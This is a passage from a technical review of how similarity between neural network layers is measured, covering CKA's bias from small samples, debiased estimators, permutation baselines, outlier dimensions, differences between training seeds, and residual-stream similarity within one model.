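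For models without fine-tuning, the best evidence that last-layer outlier dimensions affect predictions is that Macocco and colleagues found lower next-word accuracy after zeroing them. In Pythia-12B, 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the scores of the common tokens they favor as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. The other dimensions can outweigh this contribution when a rarer word is appropriate. Removing the outliers therefore keeps the dimensions that counteract the preference for common tokens but discards the main source of that preference, so a comparison of what remains would cover only one side of how the model chooses between common and rarer words.

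Standardization is a reasonable compromise when the importance of an outlier dimension is unknown, because it keeps the dimension but gives it no more weight than any other. That weight could still be too little in Pythia-12B and too much in OPT-13B, where zeroing the outliers had little effect.

### Corrected scores in late layers

A limited literature search found no 2025 or 2026 study that recomputes late-layer CKA between language models after standardization, whitening or component removal. *From Plato to Aristotle* recomputes last-layer CKA, but between language and vision models and with corrections for chance. In the closest result, from Murphy and Brostow, clipping extreme values raised the average CKA near the output, so outliers seem to have lowered measured similarity there rather than inflated it.

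Even moderate outliers could change late-layer scores considerably. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest dimension held about 9 percent of the total variance on average, with a range from 1 to 17 percent across models. Suppose a dimension with share $s$ of the variance is the only thing two layers have in common, and the rest of each layer has an effective dimension of $D$. Then

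$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{s^2}{s^2+(1-s)^2/D}$$

With $s=0.09$, CKA is 0.49 if $D$ is 100, and 0.98 if the remaining variance is spread evenly over 4,095 dimensions. If the layers are instead identical except for that one dimension, which is unrelated between them, CKA is 0.51 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

This check matters most for the drop in CKA that Usama and Chang found. If standardizing their activations raised the later score substantially, unshared outliers would explain much of the drop. If the score barely changed, that explanation would be much weaker, though large directions that aren't aligned with individual coordinates could still cause the drop.

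## Whether small samples inflate the scores

Ordinary CKA can give a high score to two layers that have nothing in common if a study uses too few inputs. Standardization, which keeps a few outlier dimensions from dominating the score, can make this inflation worse. The inflation depends on the number of inputs and each layer's effective dimension. Effective dimension can change with depth, so inflation alone could make a CKA curve rise or fall toward the late layers.

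### Why unrelated layers score above zero

Suppose the activations in $X$ and $Y$ are independent Gaussian noise, so an input's position in one layer can't be used to predict its position in the other. Let $t_X$ be the sum of the variances along $X$'s principal directions and $q_X$ the sum of the squares of those variances. The effective dimension of $X$ is $D_X=t_X^2/q_X$.

CKA compares the matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which each have $n$ diagonal entries and about $n^2$ others. A diagonal entry of $XX^\top$ is the squared length of one input's vector, which is always positive and averages $t_X$. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different inputs' vectors. It is negative as often as positive, so it averages zero, but its square averages $q_X$.

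In the numerator of CKA, the products of matching off-diagonal entries cancel on average for unrelated layers, while those of the diagonal entries add up to about $n\,t_Xt_Y$. In the denominator, every entry is squared, so nothing cancels:

$$\|XX^\top\|_F^2\approx n\,t_X^2+n^2q_X=n\,q_X(n+D_X)$$

Dividing the numerator by the square root of the product of the two layers' sums gives the chance level:

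$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{n\,t_Xt_Y}{n\sqrt{q_Xq_Y(n+D_X)(n+D_Y)}}=\sqrt{\frac{D_XD_Y}{(n+D_X)(n+D_Y)}}$$

Subtracting the column means does not remove this effect, because an exact count of the terms with centering included gives the same ratio of averages. If both layers have the same effective dimension $D$, the chance level is $D/(n+D)$.

| Effective dimension of both layers | 200 inputs | 800 inputs | 2,000 inputs | 40,960 inputs |
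|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 | <0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The bottom row shows the worst case for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, where all of them are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Real layers have a lower effective dimension, often much lower.

Inflation also hides differences between layers that do have something in common. Let $s$ be the CKA that two layers would have with unlimited inputs, and let $c=D/(n+D)$ be their chance level. With Gaussian activations and equal effective dimensions, the expected score is about

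$$c+(1-c)\,s$$

With 200 inputs and an effective dimension of 4,096, unrelated layers score 0.95 and layers with a true CKA of 0.5 score 0.98. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove the limiting case in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. If two Gaussian layers share a fixed part of their signal and the number of inputs stays the same, ordinary CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however low the true value is.

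### Outliers lower the chance level

A dominant outlier dimension lowers a layer's effective dimension, which reduces the inflation from small samples. If one dimension in a layer of width 4,096 has a standard deviation 30 times that of every other, the effective dimension is only about 31, and two unrelated layers of this kind would score 0.13 on 200 inputs. Standardization gives every dimension the same variance, which would raise their score to 0.95.

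Standardizing two such layers raises CKA from 0.13 to 0.95 even though they are pure noise, and a researcher might mistake the increase for a deep similarity that the outliers had hidden. Standardization therefore requires an estimator that corrects for sample size.

### Debiased CKA

Since the inflation comes from comparing each input with itself, the remedy is to leave those comparisons out. Simply deleting the diagonal is not quite enough, because the column means also come from the same inputs. Song and colleagues published an estimator in 2012 that solves both problems. Let $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ be the two layers' matrices of dot products, or of another kernel, with their diagonals set to zero. The unbiased estimate of HSIC is

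$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right]$$

The first term compares the layers' entries for the same pairs of inputs, and the other two do the centering. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives that the three terms together amount to averages over sets of inputs in which no input appears twice.

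Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and the denominator:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_u=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)}}$$

In the original four-input example, the bracketed expression is −16/3 for $X$ with $Y$ and 32/3 for each layer with itself, so the debiased score is −0.5.

Chun and colleagues point out that debiased CKA still has a small bias because it divides by a square root of estimates, even if each estimate is right on average. For unrelated Gaussian layers, though, the score stays close to zero, with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt2/n$, or 0.007 with 200 inputs, regardless of the effective dimension.

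### Random matrices and brain recordings

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. They say ordinary CKA reaches its maximum as columns are added, but according to the chance-level formula it can't exceed 0.71 here, because the first matrix has only 1,024 columns. Unrelated data score near 1 only when both matrices have far more columns than rows.

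They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people who had looked at the same pictures. The recordings were fMRI scans for 720 images and magnetic measurements (MEG) for 1,854 images. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each response was paired with the network's activations for a different image. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and for correctly matched MEG data, and slightly positive for correctly matched fMRI data.

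Earlier studies had found that the first visual areas of the brain resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. Murphy and colleagues recovered this pattern only with debiased CKA. Uncorrected CKA may have missed it partly because the brain areas differed greatly in size, from an average of 112 measurement points to 997. By the formula, random data of those sizes would score up to 0.37 and 0.76 against a very high-dimensional layer, on 720 images.

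Chun and colleagues object that debiasing corrects only for a limited sample of inputs. A brain recording also captures only a sample of the neurons, which makes debiased CKA too low. If $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and every neuron has the same variance, then on average

$$\mathrm{CKA}_u\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{D_X-1}{p_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{D_Y-1}{p_Y}\right)}}$$

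In one simulation by Chun and colleagues, both populations represented the inputs identically along 300 equally important directions. With 200 recorded neurons from each, the formula predicts a score of only 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues then tested a new estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling on recordings from two monkeys. They compared two sets of electrodes in the same brain region of one animal, where the score should be 1. The new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the older estimators gave much lower scores. Between the two animals, the corrected score was about 0.6 in the first visual area (V1), 0.45 in an intermediate area (V4) and 0.3 in a late one (IT).

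This second correction is usually unnecessary for language models, because researchers can record every dimension of a layer. It would matter if they kept only a random subset of the dimensions to save memory. Debiased CKA would then be too low, especially in layers with a high effective dimension.

### Permutation baselines

A researcher can also measure the chance level directly, without a formula, by shuffling one matrix:

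1. Compute the index with the rows correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that text 1 in one model is matched with, say, text 57 in the other, and compute the index again.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times.
4. Compare the real score with the shuffled ones.

With $K$ shuffles, the p-value is $(1+b)/(K+1)$, where $b$ is the number of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one. Shuffling leaves each layer's variances, outliers and effective dimension unchanged, so the baseline doesn't depend on the activations being Gaussian. The method works for any index. RSA with Pearson or Spearman correlation already averages exactly zero over all possible shuffles, but Procrustes similarity does not.

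Gröger and colleagues turn the baseline into a corrected score. They set a threshold $\tau$ that a score for unrelated layers exceeds at most 5 percent of the time, then rescale what lies above it:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The correction changes a raw score of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.84 to 0.38, while a perfect score stays at 1. For CKA, they found that this correction closely matches debiasing. Correcting linear CKA with 200 shuffles takes them about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers, because shuffling only rearranges a table of dot products they have already computed.

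Searching many pairs of layers for the highest score also inflates the result. A full heatmap can hold more than a thousand scores, and the highest will be above average even if every pair is unrelated. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with unrelated layers, the highest CKA score rose as the number of layers per model increased from 2 to 128. Correcting each score separately did not solve this, so they repeatedly applied the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recorded the highest score each time, and used those scores as the baseline.

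A baseline from free shuffling can be too low when the inputs come in groups. If half the texts are mathematics problems and half are film reviews, two layers will score above it merely because both separate mathematics from film. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups in such cases, which preserves the difference between the groups and tests only for agreement beyond it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after correction

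Gröger and colleagues used these corrections to retest the claim by Huh and colleagues that language and vision models become more alike as they improve. They kept the original design and compared 204 model pairs, each matching a language model from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA or LLaMA family with a vision model from one of five families. The ratio of dimensions to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the larger models' scores could be inflated much more.

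They then correlated each index with the language models' ranking by performance.

| Index | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, but find little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations between things. After correction, CKA with a narrow RBF kernel showed no agreement even on the distances between close neighbors. Linear CKA still showed a positive correlation of 0.45, so a little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement remains.

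Mutual k-NN hardly changes because its chance level does not depend on width, so this kind of inflation does not affect Wolfram and Schein's scores for late layers.

### Untrained models that score higher than trained ones

Sample size matters more for *Convergence Without Understanding*, which uses ordinary CKA on at most 800 problems. Its 14 models had an average pairwise CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Usama and Chang think that the untrained models are similar because they share the architectural constraints of residual streams, normalization and causal attention, and that training makes them less similar as each develops its own specialized circuits.

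Sample inflation is another possible explanation, which the paper did not test. If untrained layers spread their variance over many directions and trained layers concentrate it in a few, the untrained ones have a higher chance level. The paper does not report effective dimensions, but if they were, for example, 2,000 without training and 100 with it, the chance levels on 800 problems would be 0.71 and 0.11. The reported scores would then correspond, by the mixing formula above, to true CKA values of 0.52 for untrained models and 0.56 for trained ones, so training would have made the models slightly more alike.

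Inflation is probably not the whole explanation, however. Unrelated layers would need an effective dimension of about 5,100 to reach 0.864 on 800 problems, and most of these models have fewer dimensions than that. The untrained models also shared more nearest neighbors, 59 percent compared with 44 percent for the trained ones. With five neighbors per problem, chance would give less than 1 percent, whatever the width. The untrained models must therefore have something real in common, though it may only be a sensitivity to wording. A network with random weights may mix the vectors of a problem's tokens fairly evenly, which would place problems that share many words close together.

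Cárdenas Piepereit's untrained models, with their high CKA but few shared neighbors on a few dozen concepts, fit the inflation account better.

Usama and Chang list CKA's sensitivity to the ratio of inputs to dimensions as one of their study's limitations. They say that subtracting the mean and checking neighbor overlap reduce the concern, but only the neighbor check helps, because the inflation remains after the mean is subtracted. They also recomputed their scores on smaller random subsets of problems and report a variance below 0.008, which still allows a standard deviation of almost 0.09. Computing the untrained baseline with 200, 400 and 800 problems would be a more direct test, since inflation should shrink as problems are added.

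Some of the comparisons use far fewer problems. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The first group has a higher chance level because it is slightly smaller, but for a fixed effective dimension this can explain less than 0.03 of the 0.067 gap. Neighbor overlap was also higher on the harder problems. The score of 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved is much less informative, because with five inputs, unrelated layers with an effective dimension of only 50 would score 0.91.

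Inflation could also account for part of their main result, the drop in CKA from 0.875 to 0.274 after correctness becomes readable. An effective dimension much above 300 would have pushed CKA above 0.274 by chance alone, which suggests that the effective dimension after the split was no more than about 300. If it was 1,000 before the split, unrelated layers there would score 0.56, and part of the drop would come from the lower chance level after the split. Computing debiased CKA on the same activations would show whether this happened.

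### A debiased comparison by depth

A small, informal experiment that used debiased CKA from the start produced a different pattern. It compared six models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 texts from a general collection. The researcher recorded the residual stream at nine evenly spaced depths and compared all 81 combinations of depths for each pair of models.

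For the four pairs from different families, the highest scores were 0.18 to 0.22, and the averages over all combinations were 0.05 to 0.11. None of 500 shuffles scored as high as the real data, so the similarity was weak but very unlikely to be chance. Debiasing was worthwhile even with 10,000 texts, because without it two unrelated layers with 2,048 equally important dimensions would get a CKA of 0.17, nearly as high as the best real scores.

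Similarity between model families peaked in the late layers and then dropped sharply in the last few. This contradicts a steady decline through the last third of the network, but it fits the weaker version of late divergence, in which models diverge only just before they compute vocabulary scores. The one pair from a single family, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, still had a CKA of 0.886 at the final layer. They share a tokenizer, so this contrast would be expected if vocabulary differences cause the drop. But they also share a developer and much of their training recipe, and a single pair can't separate these causes. Similarity was also measured at only nine depths, so the drop rests on one or two measurements per model.

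Debiasing alone does not explain why these scores are so low, because Murphy and Brostow's average of 0.76 near the output was also debiased. They averaged each word's vectors over several snippets, whereas the informal experiment used general text. Its write-up does not specify which token's vector represented each text, or whether the researcher averaged over tokens. That choice could matter a great deal, because debiasing does not correct for massive activations at particular tokens.

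## How much late layers differ when only the random seed changes

Copies of a model trained from different random seeds share an architecture, training data and an objective, so they are the cleanest control for differences between model families. The seed sets the initial weights and usually the order of the training data. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) treat a new seed as the smallest change to a model, so the similarity between seeds is a rough upper bound on the similarity to expect after larger changes.

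The similarity between two seeds of one model is a baseline for interpreting scores between model families. Suppose two families have a CKA of 0.80 in an early layer and 0.50 in a late one. If two seeds of one model score 0.90 and 0.60 in those layers, training noise alone produces a drop as large as the one between families. If the seeds score 0.90 in both layers, the drop between families probably comes from something the developers did differently.

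### Objective against seed

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared the effect of the training objective with that of the seed. They trained the same transformer architecture on the same English sentences either to translate into German, to predict the next word, or to fill in masked words. They also retrained each version from different initial weights, then compared corresponding layers with projection-weighted CCA, using every token in 5,000 sentences.

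Changing the training objective altered the representations much more than changing the seed. The translation and masked-word models were more similar to each other than to the next-word model. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because both use the whole sentence and mainly represent the current token, whereas the next-word model uses only the preceding text and represents what is needed to predict the next word.

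Another of their experiments shows how the training objective affects the top layers. They sorted the vectors of common word pieces into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a vector's cluster carried about the input token. In the next-word model, this information declined steadily with depth. In the masked-word model, it declined at first, then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to reconstruct the token.

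The comparison used more than 100,000 tokens and 512 dimensions, so sample size did not inflate these scores much. Two unrelated layers would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.005. Voita and colleagues did not remove outlier dimensions, and outlier dimensions that the models share can raise projection-weighted CCA. They also drew no conclusion about whether models trained from different seeds differ more in the final layer than in other layers.

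### How two seeds can differ by a rotation alone

Training usually starts from weights drawn independently from a normal distribution centered on zero, so a set of initial weights and a rotated copy of it are equally likely. Plain gradient descent would preserve the rotation, so the two trained models would differ only by a rotation. Most language models are instead trained with the Adam optimizer, which scales the update to each weight separately. Adam therefore treats some axes differently from others, but it doesn't cause models trained from different seeds to use the same axes.

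Direct cosine similarity can then be zero for two models that arrange the inputs identically. In the four-input example, a quarter turn moves input 1 from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0, as it is for the other three inputs. Linear CKA, RSA and mutual k-NN are still all 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this idea on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a model with six layers and 512 dimensions. For each pair of seeds, he found the rotation $R$ that best fitted one model's residual stream onto the other's. He then measured how far $R$ was from $I$, the matrix that changes nothing:

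$$\|R-I\|_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

If a coordinate in one seed is unrelated to the same coordinate in the other, the diagonal entries of $R$ average zero. The distance is then $\sqrt{2\times512}=32$, and McCann found an average of 31.99.

McCann also reports that the eigenvalues of $R$ are indistinguishable from those of a uniformly random rotation. That test can't rule out a simple reordering of the columns, because moving every column one place to the right would also pass it and give a distance of 32. He ruled out reordering separately by finding that the nearest permutation was 29.6 away from $R$, about as close as expected for a random matrix.

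This is good evidence that the axes differ, but other things may differ too. To test that, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed and used it to reconstruct the activations of the others. Without rotation, the share of variance it explained ranged from 0.75 to −2.11, where a negative value means the reconstruction was worse than guessing the average activation. After rotation, the share ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

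One of his own baselines makes those high scores less impressive. On a much smaller model that checked brackets, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. Good reconstruction after rotation may therefore mainly show that the two models' high-variance directions line up, even if their activations for individual texts differ.

The responses of individual features are more informative. McCann applied one seed's autoencoder to two seeds and correlated how strongly each feature responded to the same tokens. The average correlation was at most 0.075 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 afterward. It was lowest at the final layer, where only 15 percent of features reached a correlation of 0.5, versus up to 51 percent at other layers. A rotation therefore explains much of the difference between seeds, but least at the final layer.

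The final layer seems to stand out more clearly in another of McCann's results. He trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and counted feature directions as matching when their cosine exceeded 0.5. At least 99 percent of features had a match in the intermediate layers, but only 62 percent did in the final layer. He attributes the drop to the output matrix, which is learned separately for each seed.

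However, he compared these directions without rotating them first. If the models differ by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 directions should have a cosine of about 0.16, far below the 0.91 to 0.93 that he reports for the intermediate layers. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions, and many of those directions may have barely moved during training. In that case, the matches and the drop to 62 percent would reveal little about the models.

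McCann used 65,536 tokens, or 128 per dimension, so sample size is not a serious problem. However, he did not remove outliers, which could be a serious problem because a Procrustes fit gives the largest directions the most weight.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest report that models trained with different seeds diverge in late layers. The researchers used the MultiBERTs, 25 reproductions of BERT that differ only in their seeds, and averaged the token vectors in each sentence to get a sentence vector. They suspected that the models' vectors might not be linearly related, so they trained an invertible neural network, BERT-INN, to convert one model's sentence vectors into another's.

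BERT-INN consists of a stack of simple steps. Each step splits a vector into two parts, $a$ and $b$, leaves $a$ alone, and scales and shifts $b$ by amounts that depend on $a$:

$$a'=a,\qquad b'=b\odot e^{s(a)}+t(a)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are small neural networks, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because the step leaves $a$ unchanged, we can always undo it by subtracting $t(a)$ and dividing by $e^{s(a)}$.

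Ren and colleagues compared BERT-INN with four linear methods on eight random pairs of models. The first three columns of numbers in the table show the error on held-out sentences from MNLI, SST-2 (film reviews) and MRPC (possible paraphrases). For the last column, they used pairs of models fine-tuned on MNLI, replaced one model's last-layer vectors with vectors converted from the other's, and measured how often the first model still classified correctly. Guessing would be correct about 33 percent of the time.

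| Method | Error, MNLI | Error, SST-2 | Error, MRPC | MNLI accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.150 | 30.4% |
| SVCCA | 0.118 | 0.200 | 0.085 | – |
| PWCCA | 0.053 | 0.088 | 0.039 | 39.7% |
| Linear regression | 0.102 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 37.2% |
| BERT-INN | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 75.8% |

BERT-INN did best throughout, though its lead over PWCCA on MNLI is small compared with the variation between pairs. The linear results also look doubtful. No linear map can have a lower error than least-squares regression on the sentences used to fit the regression. Yet on those sentences regression had an error of 0.100, while PWCCA, which is also linear, had an error of 0.055. Either the two errors were measured differently or the regression was not fully fitted. It is therefore unclear whether relating layers from different seeds requires a nonlinear map.

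Ren and colleagues used BERT-INN to align all 25 models at each of the 12 layers. On MNLI, the error was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, then rose gradually from 0.03 to over 0.06 across layers 7 to 12, with no sudden jump at the final layer. The researchers suggest that early layers learn low-level features common to most texts, whereas late layers capture meanings that models can represent in several ways. After fine-tuning, the error in the late layers reached 0.12, while the early layers hardly changed.

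The main weakness of this result is that the error depends on the scale of the activations. A late layer that spreads its sentences 1.7 times as widely as an early one would have three times the mean squared error, even if the fit were equally good. Dividing each error by the layer's variance would remove this problem. Scale also affects the paper's finding that attention weights are far more consistent than representations, with errors of 0.0002 to 0.0004, because attention weights are small to begin with.

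Ren and colleagues needed to test on held-out sentences, because a sufficiently flexible invertible map can carry any finite set of points onto any other. They did so with samples of 1,600 sentences, but did not correct for BERT's large outlier dimensions, which could dominate a squared error. Even a real increase in distance does not necessarily mean that the models behave differently, since *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that similarity indices tracked the stress-test behavior of BERT-medium seeds poorly at every layer.

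### Seeds in small transformers

Late layers do not always vary more between seeds than earlier layers. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) compared models that each learned a single task, with three seeds per task. CKA was higher in layers 4 to 6 than in layer 3, mostly in comparisons between models trained on different tasks. Some tasks also varied considerably between seeds. Training on more tasks made models from different seeds more alike, so no single level of seed noise applies to every model.

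Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) report in *Unraveling Syntax* that the training schedule matters too. They trained tiny transformers on text generated by artificial grammars, including one that resembles Python code, and computed linear CKA for all 435 pairs of 30 seeds. They compared the updates that attention and feed-forward steps add to the residual stream, not the stream itself.

| Model and grammar | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
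|---|---|---|
| Two layers, Python-like grammar | 0.258 | 0.535 |
| Four layers, Python-like grammar | 0.249 | 0.469 |
| Small two-layer model, simpler grammar | 0.208 | 0.311 |

When Schulz and colleagues first trained the two-layer models on part of the Python-like grammar for 20 epochs (passes through the data), the attention score rose from 0.249 to 0.303 and the feed-forward score fell from 0.535 to 0.511.

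A CKA of about 0.25 between seeds is low, and close to the 0.274 that Usama and Chang found between different language models after correctness becomes readable. A score of that size therefore doesn't by itself prove that developers' choices matter. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. Two seeds may perform the same computation in different steps, which would lower the similarity of individual updates more than that of the residual stream. The models trained from different seeds also have vectors of at most 20 numbers, while those that Usama and Chang compared have thousands.

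Because the vectors are narrow, unrelated layers would score less than 0.02 with 1,000 tokens, so even a modest evaluation set would keep sample inflation small. Schulz and colleagues centered the activations but did not otherwise control for outliers. They averaged the scores over layers, so the results can't show whether the final layer differs from the rest.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

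The rotation argument does not apply inside a feed-forward step, where the model applies a nonlinear function separately to each coordinate of a wider hidden vector. Rotating that vector beforehand would change the result. These coordinates are called neurons, and it makes sense to match them one by one.

Gurnee and colleagues did this for five seeds of GPT-2. They recorded every neuron on 100 million tokens and found its most strongly correlated counterpart in each of the other models. High correlations might arise by chance among so many candidates, so they repeated the search after mixing the neurons in each layer with a random matrix that acts approximately as a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is

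$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j\rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with an actual neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixed one.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3 percent, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160m and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16 percent. A neuron with a close counterpart in one seed usually had one in the others too, so these matches aren't coincidences between two particular models.

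Most neurons have no close counterpart when only the random seed changes. Two layers can still have high CKA or a good Procrustes fit, because they can hold the same information in different combinations of neurons. With 100 million tokens, sample size is not a concern. Correlation also standardizes each neuron, so a neuron can't dominate the comparison just because its variance is large.

The best matches tended to lie at similar depths, consistent with the view that models correspond layer by layer. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five models and found that their number grew steadily, especially in deeper layers. Over 80 percent of them remained shared at later stages. Training can therefore make deep layers more alike in this respect, although the finding concerns a small minority of neurons and isn't specific to the final layer.

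### Which layers settle last

Late layers may differ between seeds because they keep changing for longer during training. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) used linear CKA to compare checkpoints of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with each model's final version. It compared the outputs of every attention and feed-forward sublayer, from the untrained model to training step 143,000.

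In models of every size, earlier layers approached their final state sooner than later ones. The later layers of the small models reached it only toward the end of training, whereas nearly all layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model resembled their final state within the first 20 percent of training. At that point, the larger model's average CKA with its final version was 0.8 for feed-forward outputs and 0.7 for attention outputs, compared with about 0.5 for the 70- and 160-million-parameter models.

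Diehl Martinez and colleagues connect this to how many directions a layer's weights can write to. Layers whose attention weights used a larger share of the available directions tended to settle earlier, with a correlation of 1.00 in the smallest model and 0.73 in the largest. The perfect correlation is based on only six layers. For feed-forward weights, the correlation was 0.63 in the smallest model and 0.11 in the largest. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that either property causes the other.

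Outliers could also explain the effect of size. If a large model develops massive activations early and keeps them, CKA will be high from then on, even while the lower-variance directions continue to change. Diehl Martinez and colleagues centered the activations but did not remove outliers, so their scores can't rule this out.

The axes may also settle early. In one seed of Pythia-70m, McCann compared layer 3 at step 3,000 with the same layer at the end of training and found that the rotation $R$ between them was at a distance of 16.81 from $I$. That distance implies that the diagonal entries of $R$ average 0.72, compared with about zero between seeds, so much of the final coordinate system was already in place after 2 percent of training. But this result comes from one layer and one pair of checkpoints, and in *Features of SAEs are universal*, an informal account of the same work, McCann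 describes it as the most doubtful part of the experiment.

If late settling does make seeds diverge, the late layers of small models should vary most between seeds, and the difference between early and late layers should shrink as models grow. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides models to test this, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. It examined performance, intermediate representations and parameters, and found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Computing debiased CKA between seeds at each layer, with and without outlier dimensions, would test both predictions.

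## How late layers of one model resemble each other

Two layers of one model share a coordinate system, so researchers can compare their vectors directly, without the rotation needed to compare models trained from different seeds. The similarity scores are usually high, especially between late layers. The transformer's design produces much of this similarity by itself, though many researchers have concluded from the high scores that some late layers are redundant.

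### Similarity built in by the residual stream

Suppose a layer adds an update $f$ to a token's vector $x$. Let $r=\|f\|/\|x\|$ be the relative size of the update, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between $f$ and $x$. The cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output is

$$\cos(x,\,x+f)=\frac{1+rc}{\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}}$$

For an update at right angles to the vector, $c$ is 0 and the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$.

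CKA is high for the same reason. Let $X$ hold the centered vectors of all inputs and $F$ their centered updates. Suppose the two are uncorrelated and $F^\top F=r^2X^\top X$, so that the updates vary in the same directions as the stream. Then CKA between $X$ and $X+F$ is $1/(1+r^2)$.

| Relative size of the update, $r$ | Cosine of input and output | Linear CKA of input and output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
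| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Late layers are more similar to each other than early layers are because the residual stream grows as updates accumulate. Suppose every update has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so that the stream has length $\sqrt\ell$ at layer $\ell$. The cosine between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+k$ is then $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+k)}$, which is 0.58 for layers 2 and 6 but 0.94 for layers 28 and 32. The late layers score as nearly identical even though each one adds something entirely new.

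*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for pre-norm transformers, the usual design, which normalizes the input to each step but not the stream itself. With random weights, the stream's squared length grows in proportion to depth while the updates stay about the same size, so the cosine similarity between successive layers approaches 1. The derivation doesn't cover trained models, but Men and colleagues observed the same high similarity in them. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarizes a related account, the "curse of depth", in which the stream's growing variance pushes deep layers toward passing their input through unchanged.

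### Blocks in fine-tuned language models

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) found sharp boundaries between groups of similar layers, whereas accumulation alone should make similarity fade gradually as layers get farther apart. They fine-tuned three BERT-type models (RoBERTa-base, ALBERT-large and ELECTRA-base) separately on twelve tasks, including entailment, paraphrase detection, review classification and multiple-choice questions. They then computed CKA between layers on each task's validation examples, using only the vector of the classifier token, a special token whose final vector goes to the part of the model that gives the answer.

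Before fine-tuning, the similarity between ALBERT's layers decreased gradually with distance. After fine-tuning on an entailment task, the 24 layers split into two blocks, roughly the first 10 and the last 14, with high CKA within each block and low CKA between them. Almost every RoBERTa and ALBERT model had such blocks. They were often sharper in RoBERTa, perhaps because ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, which makes an abrupt change between layers harder.

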